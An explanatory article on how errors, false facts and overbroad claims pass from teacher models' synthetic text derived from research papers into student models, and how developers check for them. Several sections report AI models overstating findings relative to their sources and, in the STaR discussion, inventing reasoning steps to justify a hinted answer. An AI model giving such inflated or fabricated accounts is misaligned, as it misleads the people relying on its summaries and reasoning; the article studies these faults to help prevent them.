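# Training language models on synthetic text from scientific papers: how errors, false facts and habits of style are passed on, and how developers check for them

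## What the training text is and how a model learns from it

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. To make a model better at science, developers often train it on material derived from research papers. They often have another language model write this material, which can include summaries, questions with answers, and worked reasoning. Text that a language model writes for use as training data is called synthetic text. The model that writes it is called the teacher, and the model that learns to imitate it is called the student.

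The method is cheap and often works, but nothing in the training compares a sentence with the facts. A student model learns a wrong sentence the same way as a right one, so the result depends on what the teacher model wrote and what anyone checked before training.

### Tokens, stored knowledge and two ways to add to it

A model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, part of a rare word or a punctuation mark. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical book on training methods, gives the example of a freshly pretrained model that is asked for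 the capital of France. The model may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because quiz questions tend to come in lists.

Stored knowledge means the facts that a model can produce from its parameters, without being given a document. A question that tests for them is a closed-book question. These facts exist only as tendencies to make some continuations more probable than others, and a model can hold a fact and still fail to use it. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave eight model configurations 2,925 questions that required telling two similar scientists apart. Error rates in one setting ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%, and many of the errors came from models that got the relevant facts right when asked about them one at a time.

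Developers have two common ways to train an existing model further by imitation. Continued pretraining continues next-token prediction on new running text, such as papers or rewritten papers. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce finished answers to prompts. The two methods use nearly the same calculation, but continued pretraining normally includes every token, whereas fine-tuning often includes only those in the answer. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), for example, describes medical fine-tuning in which a mask removes the prompt from the calculation.

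### The imitation loss

Training needs a number to reduce, and that number is the loss. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) derives it in two lines. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Take the logarithm, and the product becomes a sum. Put a minus sign in front, so that lower is better:

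$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y_t is the answer's token at position t, and y_{<t} is the answer's tokens before it. (Continued pretraining has no separate prompt, so x drops out.) The lower the probability the model gave a token, the more that token adds to the loss. A token given probability 0.9 adds 0.11, one given 0.5 adds 0.69, and one given 0.01 adds 4.61.

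An invented example shows what this does to a false sentence. Suppose a trial of 84 adults at two hospitals found that, over 12 weeks, a drug lowered a symptom score by 3.1 points more than placebo did, but had no effect in patients over 65. Suppose also that in the sentence "In patients over 65 the drug had no effect", the student gives "no" and "some" a probability of 0.2 each as the next word after "had".

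If the teacher wrote "no", the loss at this token is −log 0.2, or about 1.61. Training then adjusts the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the slope of the loss with respect to the written token's score as p − 1, where p is the model's probability for that token, so "no" gets an upward push of 0.8 while "some" gets a downward push of 0.2. If the teacher wrote "some" instead, the sentence would be false, but the loss would still be 1.61, and "some" would get the upward push of 0.8 and "no" the downward push of 0.2.

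A false sentence can push the student harder than a true one. The push depends only on the student's probability for the written token, so a student that already favoured the true word, with "no" at 0.4 and "some" at 0.05, would get a push of 0.6 from the true sentence and 0.95 from the false one. Li and colleagues note that an improbable token may be valuable new information or a mistake, and that fine-tuning makes a large correction in both cases. Such corrections can also overwrite sound knowledge that the model already had.

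Even when single tokens push on a model equally, this does not fully determine what the model writes, because many examples act on the same parameters at once. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, solved once correctly and once wrongly. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability shared between it and all the wrong solutions that the error generator could produce. When the errors were random, a model of 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0%. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, it gave the correct solution 48.8%, which shows no preference for the truth. The contrast persisted in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, though one false rule that was constructed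 differently did become less probable relative to the correct solution, and the reason is not yet known.

These are small models doing school mathematics, so the results may not hold for a commercial model learning medicine. They are still a concern for synthetic text, because when a teacher model makes the same kind of mistake in paper after paper, its mistakes are more like the consistent rule than random noise.

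Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining on error-free text still leads to errors, especially on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. So a wrong answer from a student model does not by itself show that the error came from its teacher model.

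### Distillation, and what "reward-free" means

Training a student model on a teacher model's outputs is called distillation. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Lambert distinguishes two uses of the word. In the older, technical sense, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In the looser sense used today, the student trains on text the teacher generated. The looser sense is the relevant one for text made from papers.

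The two are closer than they look. Write q for the teacher's probabilities and p for the student's. The student's average loss on the teacher's text is

$$H(q,p) = H(q) + D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

where H(q) measures how unpredictable the teacher's own text is, and the last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Training cannot change H(q), so all it can do is shrink the divergence, which reaches zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A perfect student would therefore make the teacher's mistakes, and make them as often as the teacher does.

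In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts and something scores them. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a simple version in which a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and training maximises the expected score. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares this update rule with that of imitation. Both raise the log-probability of a piece of text, but only reinforcement learning multiplies the increase by the score. A false answer that scores 0 therefore gets no increase, whereas imitation would give it the full amount. "Reward-free" training is imitation alone, without any score for correctness, and includes both supervised fine-tuning and continued pretraining. Using a score does not guarantee truth. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while accuracy on exact answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Reinforcement learning also requires a score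 that can be computed, which is easy for arithmetic and much harder for the question of what a clinical trial showed.

### Why developers have a model rewrite the papers

Developers can also skip the teacher and train on the papers themselves. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data Darwinism Part I*, using a corpus of 900 billion tokens from scientific books and papers. They pretrained their own models on text that excluded science, so that they could attribute any gain to the scientific text. In its original wording, that text gave negligible gains, even after filtering. They attribute this to its density, because researchers write papers for experts, leave out steps of reasoning and do not define terms.

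Then they had language models clean the text and expand it by spelling out missing steps and explaining jargon. The whole process added 1.36 points to the average benchmark score, 0.98 of them from the expansion. Compared with a competitive mixture of other training text, the finished corpus gave an advantage of 2.95 points in the 7-billion-parameter model, and 8.40 points on questions drawn from scientific literature that the researchers had held out. The comparison was carefully controlled and shows a real, though modest, benefit from synthetic text on general benchmarks.

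Summaries and paraphrases are the simplest kind of synthetic text, and developers use them mostly in continued pretraining. Developers can produce them in large amounts. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) used a model to rephrase web documents into 486 billion tokens of text. With one of the prompts, the model makes a table of a document's key information and then writes a question-answer pair about the table.

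Supervised fine-tuning needs prompts, so question-answer pairs suit it, but few papers contain such pairs. Pu, Zhao and Yin (2026) point out in *PAPER2LLM++* that a paper reports findings and does not supply training examples or rewards. They took 30 papers about failures of language models and had a teacher write practice examples from the findings. They tested each paper separately, and 24 of the 30 led to gains on questions kept out of training.

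Reasoning traces, the written steps a model produces before its final answer, are the most ambitious product. *LegalOne* (2026), which presents a family of legal models, generated traces from academic papers, commentaries and textbooks because the logic in these sources is often implicit or fragmented. Traces are also long. By Lambert's figures, Stanford Alpaca, an early set of instructions and answers from 2023, had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens. OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning set from 2025, had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, roughly forty times as many per prompt.

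Developers can hardly afford to pay experts to write that much text. Even marking which of two answers is better, a much smaller job, costs $1 to $10 or more per prompt when a person does it and less than a cent when a model does, by Lambert's estimate.

### Three ways for a sentence to be wrong

A teacher's sentence may lack support in the source paper, or it may be false, and these are separate faults. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) checked machine-written summaries for the first fault, and failed a summary if any part of it lacked support in the input document. An unsupported statement is one that the source paper does not back, whether or not it is true. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* that a reference text may entail a claim, entail its opposite, or do neither. In the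 last case, the text alone cannot show whether the claim is true.

Many unsupported claims are true. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in machine summaries of news articles. Of these, 441 were absent from the article but correct, and 421 were absent and either wrong or impossible to confirm. For example, one article mentioned only "Mr Juncker", and the summary correctly added his first name and his title, European Commission President.

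A statement is false if it is wrong about the world, even if it matches its source exactly. *HalluLens* (2025) gives the example of time-sensitive knowledge, where a model may repeat its source faithfully and still be wrong because the facts have since changed.

An over-broad statement claims wider scope or more certainty than the source paper does. Small changes in wording can cause this. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) describes replacing a quantified result with a generic one, and changing "lowered" to "lowers", which turns a finding about a particular sample into a present-day claim about everyone. People often overgeneralize in this way too. In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) compared findings in papers with news reports and tweets about the same findings.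 Although they chose pairs whose content matched closely, 49% of the reports were more general than the paper. Human annotators agreed only weakly on these labels, so the exact share is uncertain, but reports can clearly overgeneralize even when their content closely matches the paper's.

Each fault can occur alone, as the invented trial shows. If the paper does not name the city where the hospitals are and the teacher adds the right one, the statement is unsupported, but it is true and no broader than the paper. If the paper misprints the year in which the trial began and the teacher copies it, the statement is fully supported but false. Finally, suppose that the teacher writes "The drug lowers the symptom score in adults of 65 or under", and that this is true. The sentence is based on a passage in the paper, but it covers everyone in the age group, while the researchers studied 84 people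 at two hospitals. Strictly speaking, it is also unsupported, since the paper does not back the broader claim. The separate name is still useful because anyone who looks for the passage on which the sentence is based will find one.

Deleting every unsupported statement would be a crude remedy because it could remove useful material. Qin and colleagues got most of their gain from processing by expanding the text with explanations, definitions and analogies that the original papers left out. Some of these additions necessarily go beyond what the papers support.

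Here is one faulty line of each form that a teacher might write from the invented trial:

| Form | Faulty line | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | "The drug reduces symptoms in adults." | Over-broad: the age limit, the 12 weeks and the small sample are gone. |
| Question-answer pair | Question: "Which side effect did patients on the drug report most often?" Answer: "Nausea." | Unsupported: the paper has nothing on side effects. |
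| Reasoning step | "The patient is 70, and the drug beat placebo by 3.1 points, so this patient's score should fall by about 3.1 points more than on placebo." | False: the drug had no effect in patients over 65. |

Faults can also overlap. If the trial's result holds generally, the summary line is both too broad and false for anyone over 65. The answer "Nausea" might be correct, but nobody could check it from the paper. The reasoning step uses a real number from the trial and an inference that looks sensible, and it is wrong only because it leaves out the sentence about older patients.

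## Turning papers into summaries and question-answer pairs

Developers who make synthetic text from papers usually choose the papers first, then convert the PDF files to text, cut the text into passages, prompt a teacher model to write from the passages, and store its output with the source passage. Errors can enter at each step, including those before the teacher model writes anything.

Two published pipelines show the procedure in detail. In *CS-54K*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) turned papers on artificial intelligence into about 54,000 question-answer pairs, most of them for training. In *Automated MCQA Benchmarking at Scale*, Gokdemir, Getty and colleagues (2025) made more than 16,000 multiple-choice questions from about 22,000 articles and abstracts in radiation and cancer biology. They used these questions as a test rather than as training data, but a developer could make training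 questions the same way.

### Choosing the papers

Which papers developers use depends largely on which are available. Wang and colleagues started with about 66,000 papers from six conferences and kept the 14,474 that had open licences. Gokdemir and colleagues ran a keyword search on Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research, and downloaded 14,115 full papers and 8,433 abstracts. Neither team selected papers by whether their findings had held up, and neither describes a check for retractions. A retracted paper with the right licence or keywords would therefore get in, and its withdrawn result would become training text.

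A paper that was correct when it was published can also go out of date, and this happens quickly in research on AI itself. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of papers that evaluate AI systems, estimates that 52.5% of their abstracts draw a conclusion about AI as a class from tests of particular models. It gives the hypothetical example of a clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, without a reasoning mode or web search, and concludes in its abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A teacher model could summarise that abstract accurately and still produce a misleading sentence.

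Some papers cite work that does not exist. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, extracted about 740,000 references from all 17,842 papers at three computational-linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. They looked up the titles in databases and checked the suspicious ones by hand. They found invented references in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the latest conference in the sample, 3.7% of papers had at least one. The true figures may be higher, because the search covered only references that mentioned certain venues. An invented reference does not make a paper's own findings wrong, and the authors may have copied it in good faith from a reference manager. But the CS-54K teacher generated questions about "previous methods", among other topics, and a teacher could easily generate one about a method that nobody published.

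Papers may also be getting less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use. There is weaker evidence that papers are also becoming less consistent. Hossain, Mokarrama and Alhoori, in *Quantifying Contextual Hallucinations in NLP Research Papers*, found more papers in 2023 and 2024 with paragraphs that did not fit the paper's abstract, but they relied on automatic classifiers whose combined result was wrong on 15% of the examples that people checked.

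Developers also choose between abstracts and full papers. Abstracts are easier to get because publishers often keep the full text behind a paywall. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an open model from OpenAI rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly papers stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. The discussion was the most cautious in six of eight journals. The two exceptions covered the humanities and the social sciences. Thelwall used one model and did not compare it with human readers, arguing that the question was how a model would interpret the text, which is also what matters to a developer. The results suggest that findings are stated more confidently in a corpus of abstracts than in the full papers. More than a third of the documents in the radiation biology collection were abstracts.

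### From PDF to passages

A PDF file records where characters go on a page, but often little about the order in which to read them, so conversion software has to work out the columns, tables and equations. Wang and colleagues used MinerU for this, and Gokdemir and colleagues used AdaParse.

Sakai and colleagues report that GROBID, a tool that extracts references, frequently missed everything after the first page of a reference list, and in some cases found only about 10 of 50 references. They worked around this by using MinerU to find the reference blocks first. Even so, only 5.45% of the 2,256 papers in which they had flagged exactly one reference as suspicious contained an invented one. They attributed many of the false alarms to errors in character recognition and parsing, and to the limits of their title matching.

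Broken tables and equations are harder to notice than missing references because the converted text can look normal. If the software shifts one column of a results table, every number in that column ends up under the wrong heading. If it loses the formatting of an exponent, 10⁵ becomes 105. The teacher model then writes a sentence that matches the converted text but contradicts the paper.

Wang and colleagues' pipeline does not yet process figures and tables, which they leave for a later version. Two experts checked 160 of its question-answer pairs, and those about experimental results passed least often, at 82.5% compared with 92.2% overall. The lack of tables may be part of the reason, since papers put many of their results there, but the check did not separate this from other causes.

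The next step is to cut the papers into passages. Wang and colleagues divided each paper into segments and computed an embedding for each segment, a list of numbers that lets software find texts with similar meanings. Gokdemir and colleagues used a biomedical language model to cut their documents into 173,318 passages, about eight per document, and had the teacher model write one question from each passage.

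Papers often state a claim and its limits pages apart. The methods section describes who took part, and an exception may get one sentence near the end of the results. A teacher model that writes from a single passage cannot include a condition stated in another. Retrieving several passages, as Wang and colleagues did, should help, but the software picks passages that resemble the question, and a sentence about an exception may not resemble it closely.

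### How teachers broaden claims

Even when given the right text, a teacher model may make broader claims than the text does. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee report the largest test of this on single papers in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They collected 4,900 summaries from 10 models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. The texts came from leading journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *The Lancet*.

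They looked for three kinds of broad claim. The previous section described two of them: a generic claim that replaces a quantified result, and a change from the past tense to the present. The third is a recommendation where the original researchers had only described a finding. In one case, the researchers wrote that their results supported using a Mediterranean diet to prevent further heart disease, and the model wrote that patients should consider it as a preferred diet.

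A model's summary of a paper can leave out much of what the paper found. In one diabetes trial, researchers concluded that dulaglutide, at one of two weekly doses, improved blood-sugar control more than placebo did through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were taking certain other drugs, and that it had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for improving blood-sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes. It omitted the doses, the comparison with placebo and the 26-week period, and added the word "safe".

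Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad claim of one of the three kinds. The table shows how many additional summaries contained one when the model was simply asked for a summary, and when it was also told not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | not tested |
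| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |
| Claude 2 | −1 | not tested |

The models ranged from one that did no worse than the abstracts to one that broadened most of them. Across all the prompts, the rates for LLaMA 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek varied from 26% to 73%.

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely in every model that Peters and Chin-Yee tried it on except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and raised the odds of one by a factor of 1.90 over all the models. They suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, just as telling people not to think of something can bring it to mind, but they did not test this explanation. Temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token, had a clearer effect. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token,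 than at 0.7. A developer who runs a teacher through a programming interface can often choose the temperature, so lowering it is easy to try.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had 4.85 times the experts' odds of containing a broad conclusion (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Because this ratio compares odds rather than frequencies, if 20% of the experts' summaries had contained such a conclusion, about 55% of the models' would have. The comparison left out Claude, which had done best on the abstracts.

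The source of this habit is not settled. Chin-Yee suggests in Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* that models may pick it up from their training texts. If so, a student model trained on broadened summaries would see more examples of the same habit.

### Whether a broader claim is a mistake

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that a broader claim may be reasonable. Researchers study samples to learn about people outside them, and readers expect a summary to tell them what a study means. Abstracts are about the most restrained writing scientists do, so comparing summaries with abstracts means counting a lot of ordinary inference as error. Grawitch therefore thinks the study measured departures from the wording but did not show which were exaggerations.

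Peters and Chin-Yee had accepted much of this in their paper. They write that broad claims are essential to science when the evidence supports them, and that they did not assess whether it did. They judged summaries by how faithful they were to the text, because someone who asks only for a summary has not asked the model to extend the conclusions.

Grawitch argues that discussion sections routinely go further than abstracts do. Thelwall's ratings suggest the opposite for a paper's main result, although a discussion can state that result carefully and still speculate about what it implies. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret general statements of this kind. It found that DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its broad readings with established knowledge or related findings, which is sometimes appropriate. It also warns that models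 may summarise findings more broadly than the experts who produced them would accept.

Fidelity to the paper seems the better standard for training text. Someone who reads a summary can open the paper, but a student model gets only the sentence, with nothing to show whether the teacher model broadened the claim for a good reason or just out of habit. It is also much easier to check a sentence against a paper than against the whole of medicine. However, a model trained only on narrow statements about single trials may not learn what usually works. Developers can get general statements from reviews of many studies, whose authors have already weighed the evidence.

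### What newer models do

Peters and Chin-Yee tested their newest models in March 2025, and all of them are now old. Grawitch tried the same prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not reliably see the broadening, but this was an informal test on one article. *Not too long do read* (2025) tested models on very short summaries of papers and found that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss kept strictly to the papers' vocabulary and structure. This is somewhat encouraging, but a summary can use only the researchers' own words and still leave out an exception to their findings.

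The most recent large measurement suggests that the problem persists. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) had seven systems write research reports from many sources. Language models then searched the cited documents for evidence for and against each main conclusion, and scored the conclusion from 1 (fits the evidence) to 5. A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially stronger than the evidence. On every set of questions, at least 22% of each system's conclusions scored 3 or more. The share was 23–32% for the two GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Sol, 45–54% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research.

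These percentages are not exact. A human annotator who scored some of the same conclusions agreed with 62% of the scores of 3 or more. The rates may also not apply to summaries of single papers, which are easier to write than a report from many sources. The ranking should not be carried over either, because Claude models stayed closest to the text in 2025, while the GPT models did here. An earlier model's good results on a different task are therefore weak evidence that its successor will be a good teacher.

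Singha Roy and colleagues found that the systems repeatedly joined separately supported findings into a conclusion that no source had tested. One report claimed that very large models would stay fast with three computation-saving techniques combined, although the evidence covered each technique only on its own. Any teacher that works from several passages could make the same mistake. For CS-54K, Wang and colleagues told their teacher to combine several pieces of evidence into one answer when no single sentence was enough. They also prohibited unsupported additions, but combining evidence this way could still produce an untested conclusion.

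Singha Roy and colleagues also tested two remedies, separately and together. One was to supply the full documents, because the systems had mostly worked from search snippets and Luna had opened only 19% of the documents it cited. The other was to add instructions to match claims to the evidence. The table gives the share of conclusions that were still materially too strong.

| Condition | GPT Luna 5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
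|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Each remedy helped on its own, and the two together removed more than half of the problem. This seems to be the opposite of the 2025 result, in which asking for accuracy backfired. The models, the task and the wording of the instructions all differed, so it is unclear which one explains the different results. Still, it is fairly clear that an instruction to respect the limits of the evidence works much better when the text given to the teacher model includes those limits. A pipeline that cuts papers into passages may leave them out.

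### Writing questions and answers

To create question-answer pairs, Wang and colleagues began with eight topics, such as a paper's motivation, methods and experimental results. For each topic, a model wrote several versions of a basic request for questions. The software then retrieved passages related to each version, and the teacher used them to write specific questions. For each question, the software retrieved passages again and the teacher wrote an answer, with instructions to use only those passages.

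Gokdemir and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one passage at a time and prompted it to summarise and expand the passage, then write a question with seven options, one of them correct. The model can add unsupported statements when it expands the passage, before it writes the question.

Both teams then used automatic filters, with these yields:

| | CS-54K | Radiation and cancer biology |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 14,474 papers | 14,115 papers and 8,433 abstracts |
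| Candidate questions | about 600,000 | 173,318 |
| Questions kept | 54,076 | 16,680 |
| Share kept | about 9% | about 10% |
| Questions kept per document | 3.7 | 0.7 |

Both teams discarded about nine candidates out of ten, including questions that were vague or trivial rather than false. Some of the candidates they kept were still incorrect. If the experts' pass rate of 92.2% held throughout CS-54K, about 3,900 of the 50,026 pairs that Wang and colleagues set aside for training would be faulty.

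Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on those pairs. Its score on 4,050 pairs kept for testing rose from 35.78 to 43.11 out of 100. The model had to answer without seeing the papers. The test questions were new to it but came from the same collection of papers, so the gain does not show that it would do better on other research. Wang and colleagues also report that the fine-tuned model gave concise summaries of results but often made up numbers or attributed results to the wrong method.

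The simplest fault in a question is a reference to a paper that the student will never see, as in "What is the motivation of this work?" Wang and colleagues banned such phrases and told the teacher to write for a reader who knew nothing of the text. But a question can name its subject and still be nearly impossible to answer without having read the paper. One of their test questions is about the hardware that researchers used in work on INCLUDE-BASE, and the answer is a single NVIDIA A100 processor. The experts' check would not have caught this problem, because they judged whether the paper contained the answer. A student that trains on such pairs has to memorise an obscure detail or learn to produce something that looks like one.

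A question may also have two right answers. Suppose that a teacher writes a question about the limits of the invented trial from the previous section, and marks "It lasted only 12 weeks" as correct and "It took place at only two hospitals" as wrong, though both are limits. The risk grows when the teacher writes wrong options from a single passage, because the next page or another paper may support an option that the passage does not. Gokdemir and colleagues scored their questions partly on how plausible the wrong options were. Plausible options make the test harder, but the most plausible option marked wrong is sometimes correct.

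The third fault is a question with a false premise, such as "Why does the drug work so well in patients over 65?" when the trial found no such effect. Fine-tuning often leaves the prompt out of the loss, but this gives little protection because the answer will also contain the false claim. Milder versions are common. The CS-54K prompt gives "Why [specific subject] matters?" as an example of a good question, though it assumes that the subject matters. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed a similar effect in their reports. When asked which of two approaches was more promising, the system tended to pick one and drop the qualifications. Wang and colleagues, however, told their teacher model to reply that the context held no relevant information if it could not answer without speculating.

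### Training a small model to write the summaries

A strong teacher model costs money for every paper it summarises, so some developers train a cheaper model to do the work. In *Efficient Scientific Summarization Through Frontier LLM Distillation* (2026), NSPDI, a research group at the University of Virginia, trained two open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and LLaMA 3.3 70B, on Claude Opus 4.6's summaries of 1,500 papers in computer science, physics and mathematics. The training adjusted only a small set of added parameters. The result can run on a single consumer graphics card without an internet connection, which matters to government agencies that are not allowed to send documents to an outside company.

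NSPDI puts the cost of summarising 100,000 papers with Claude at about $2,000, or two cents each. At the rates it quotes, two cents would buy at most 8,000 tokens of input, with nothing left to pay for the summary. Many full papers are longer than that, so the papers were probably short or shortened, and a shortened paper may have lost its limitations section.

The researchers had difficulty measuring success because several widely used automatic metrics scored summaries that copied text verbatim above better ones that brought the information together. They concluded that people still need to review summaries for high-stakes work. They did not mention that copying has the advantage of keeping a sentence's past tense and numbers. A developer who stops rewarding copying therefore needs a separate check on whether the summaries claim more than the papers do.

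On a far larger scale, Schuhmann, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *OSSAS (Open Source Summaries at Scale)*, gathered about 100 million papers and trained two models, of 12 and 14 billion parameters, to write summaries in a fixed format. At two cents each, 100 million summaries would cost $2 million, which explains the appeal of a small summariser. If one summary in a hundred had a fault, a million would be faulty. A model trained on those summaries would learn from a summariser that was itself trained on a teacher model's summaries.

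### The invented trial in the pipeline

The invented trial shows how a pipeline can lose the limits of a finding even when every sentence is true. Suppose the abstract reads: "In 84 adults at two hospitals, the drug lowered the symptom score by 3.1 points more than placebo over 12 weeks." The methods section repeats the number of patients. The sentence "In patients over 65 the drug had no effect" appears only once, near the end of the results.

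If the developer collects only abstracts, "not over 65" is lost at the first step. Even if the developer has the full paper and it converts cleanly, the software still cuts it into passages. One describes the patients, another gives the main result, and a third contains the sentence about older patients. A teacher model given only the main-result passage has neither "in 84 adults" nor "not over 65".

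Retrieval can recover some of the lost details. If the teacher's query is "How does the drug affect the symptom score?", the software returns the passage with the main result. It also returns the passage that describes the patients, because that passage mentions the symptom score too, and this recovers "in 84 adults". The passage about older patients ranks lower and isn't returned, so "not over 65" is still missing.

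The teacher then writes its answer, which its instructions call for to be concise and make sense on its own: "The drug lowers the symptom score by 3.1 points more than placebo over 12 weeks." The detail "in 84 adults" is permanently lost at this step, and the change from "lowered" to "lowers" broadens the claim further.

Last, the developer stores the source with the pair. Gokdemir and colleagues keep the passage, an identifier and the path to the original file, which is good practice because it lets anyone trace a question back to its paper. The stored source helps only if the checker uses it, and the first filter for CS-54K gave its judge model just the question and the answer. In this example, even a careful checker with the passage might approve the pair, because the passage contains the 3.1 points, the placebo and the 12 weeks. The passage does not include the sentence about older patients,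 so the checker has no reason to notice that the pair omits it.

The developer can prevent this by attaching to every passage a short note on the study's sample, duration and any exceptions, or by giving both the teacher and the checker the whole paper. The question could then be "In a 12-week trial of 84 adults at two hospitals, how did the drug compare with placebo?", and the answer "It lowered the symptom score by 3.1 points more than placebo, but it had no effect in patients over 65."

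## Producing reasoning text from papers and questions

A question-answer pair doesn't show a student model how to work out the answer. Developers who want the student to reason also need reasoning traces, and because papers leave out most of the reasoning, a teacher model has to write the steps.

Developers get reasoning steps from a teacher model in three ways. They can have the model solve a question unaided and keep the trace if the final answer is right, although bad reasoning sometimes leads to a right answer. They can show the model the answer and ask for steps that lead to it, which makes the model more likely to invent facts. Or they can give it a finished paper and ask how the researchers might have reasoned, in which case all of the deliberation is invented.

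### Keeping traces that end in the right answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, set the pattern for the first two methods by training GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on reasoning it had written itself. They gave it about ten worked examples, had it write reasoning and an answer for each question in a training set, and threw away every trace with a wrong answer. Then they fine-tuned the original model on the remaining traces, had the improved model write new ones, and repeated this until the scores stopped rising. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life, the final model scored 68.8%, compared with 60.0% for GPT-J trained to give answers without reasoning.

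The method assumes that traces with right answers are better than traces with wrong ones. That is probably true on average, but Zelikman and colleagues list many exceptions. One question was where a small dog would be barking after a squirrel ran up to its home. The model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs, and gave a tree as the answer. The premise is true and the answer is right, but the premise does not support the answer. Another trace, about someone whose hand hurt after hitting a bottle, included the claim that the bottle was broken, which was not in the question.

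Guessing also gets bad traces through the filter. Suppose a teacher can work out a share k of the questions and guesses among n options on the rest. The share of kept traces that end in a lucky guess is then

$$\frac{1-k}{nk+1-k}$$

If the teacher can work out 60% of the questions and guesses the rest at random, guesses make up 12% of its correct answers with five options and 25% with yes-or-no questions. If it can work out only 20%, the share with five options rises to 44%. Extra attempts increase the share further, because four independent guesses at a five-option question include a correct one 59% of the time. Zelikman and colleagues sampled at higher temperatures to try to collect more traces. They got more right answers with wrong reasoning, and the models they trained this way were consistently worse.

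The filter works better in mathematics, where a numerical answer is hard to guess, and developers still use it there. Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, had a teacher model correct a small student model's failed solutions and discarded every correction with a wrong final answer. They then chose the remaining correction whose first sentences after the mistake were most probable under the student. This selection favours steps the student can learn but doesn't test whether they are true.

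Filtering traces by whether they reach the reference answer works less well for questions made from papers. Many of these questions have short answers that the teacher model could guess, and a model often wrote the reference answer, as in CS-54K. If the reference answer is wrong, the filter discards correct traces and keeps those that repeat the mistake.

### Showing the teacher the answer

Keeping only the reasoning that reaches the right answer leaves no examples for questions the teacher gets wrong, which tend to be the hard ones. Zelikman and colleagues had the model try these questions again with the right answer marked as a hint. They then removed the hint from the training example, as if the model had reached the answer alone. This step, which they called rationalization, raised the CommonsenseQA score from 68.8% to 72.5%, but raised the score on grade-school mathematics only from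 10.1% to 10.7%.

If a teacher model is given the answer but can't produce the real reasoning behind it, it can invent steps that pass the filter, because the filter checks only the answer. The steps may not even support that answer. In one run, Zelikman and colleagues left some hints visible during training, and the model learned that the hinted answer was always right. When asked where a man might have waited for his wife to arrive from France, the model gave reasons for the airport but answered "train station", the answer marked correct.

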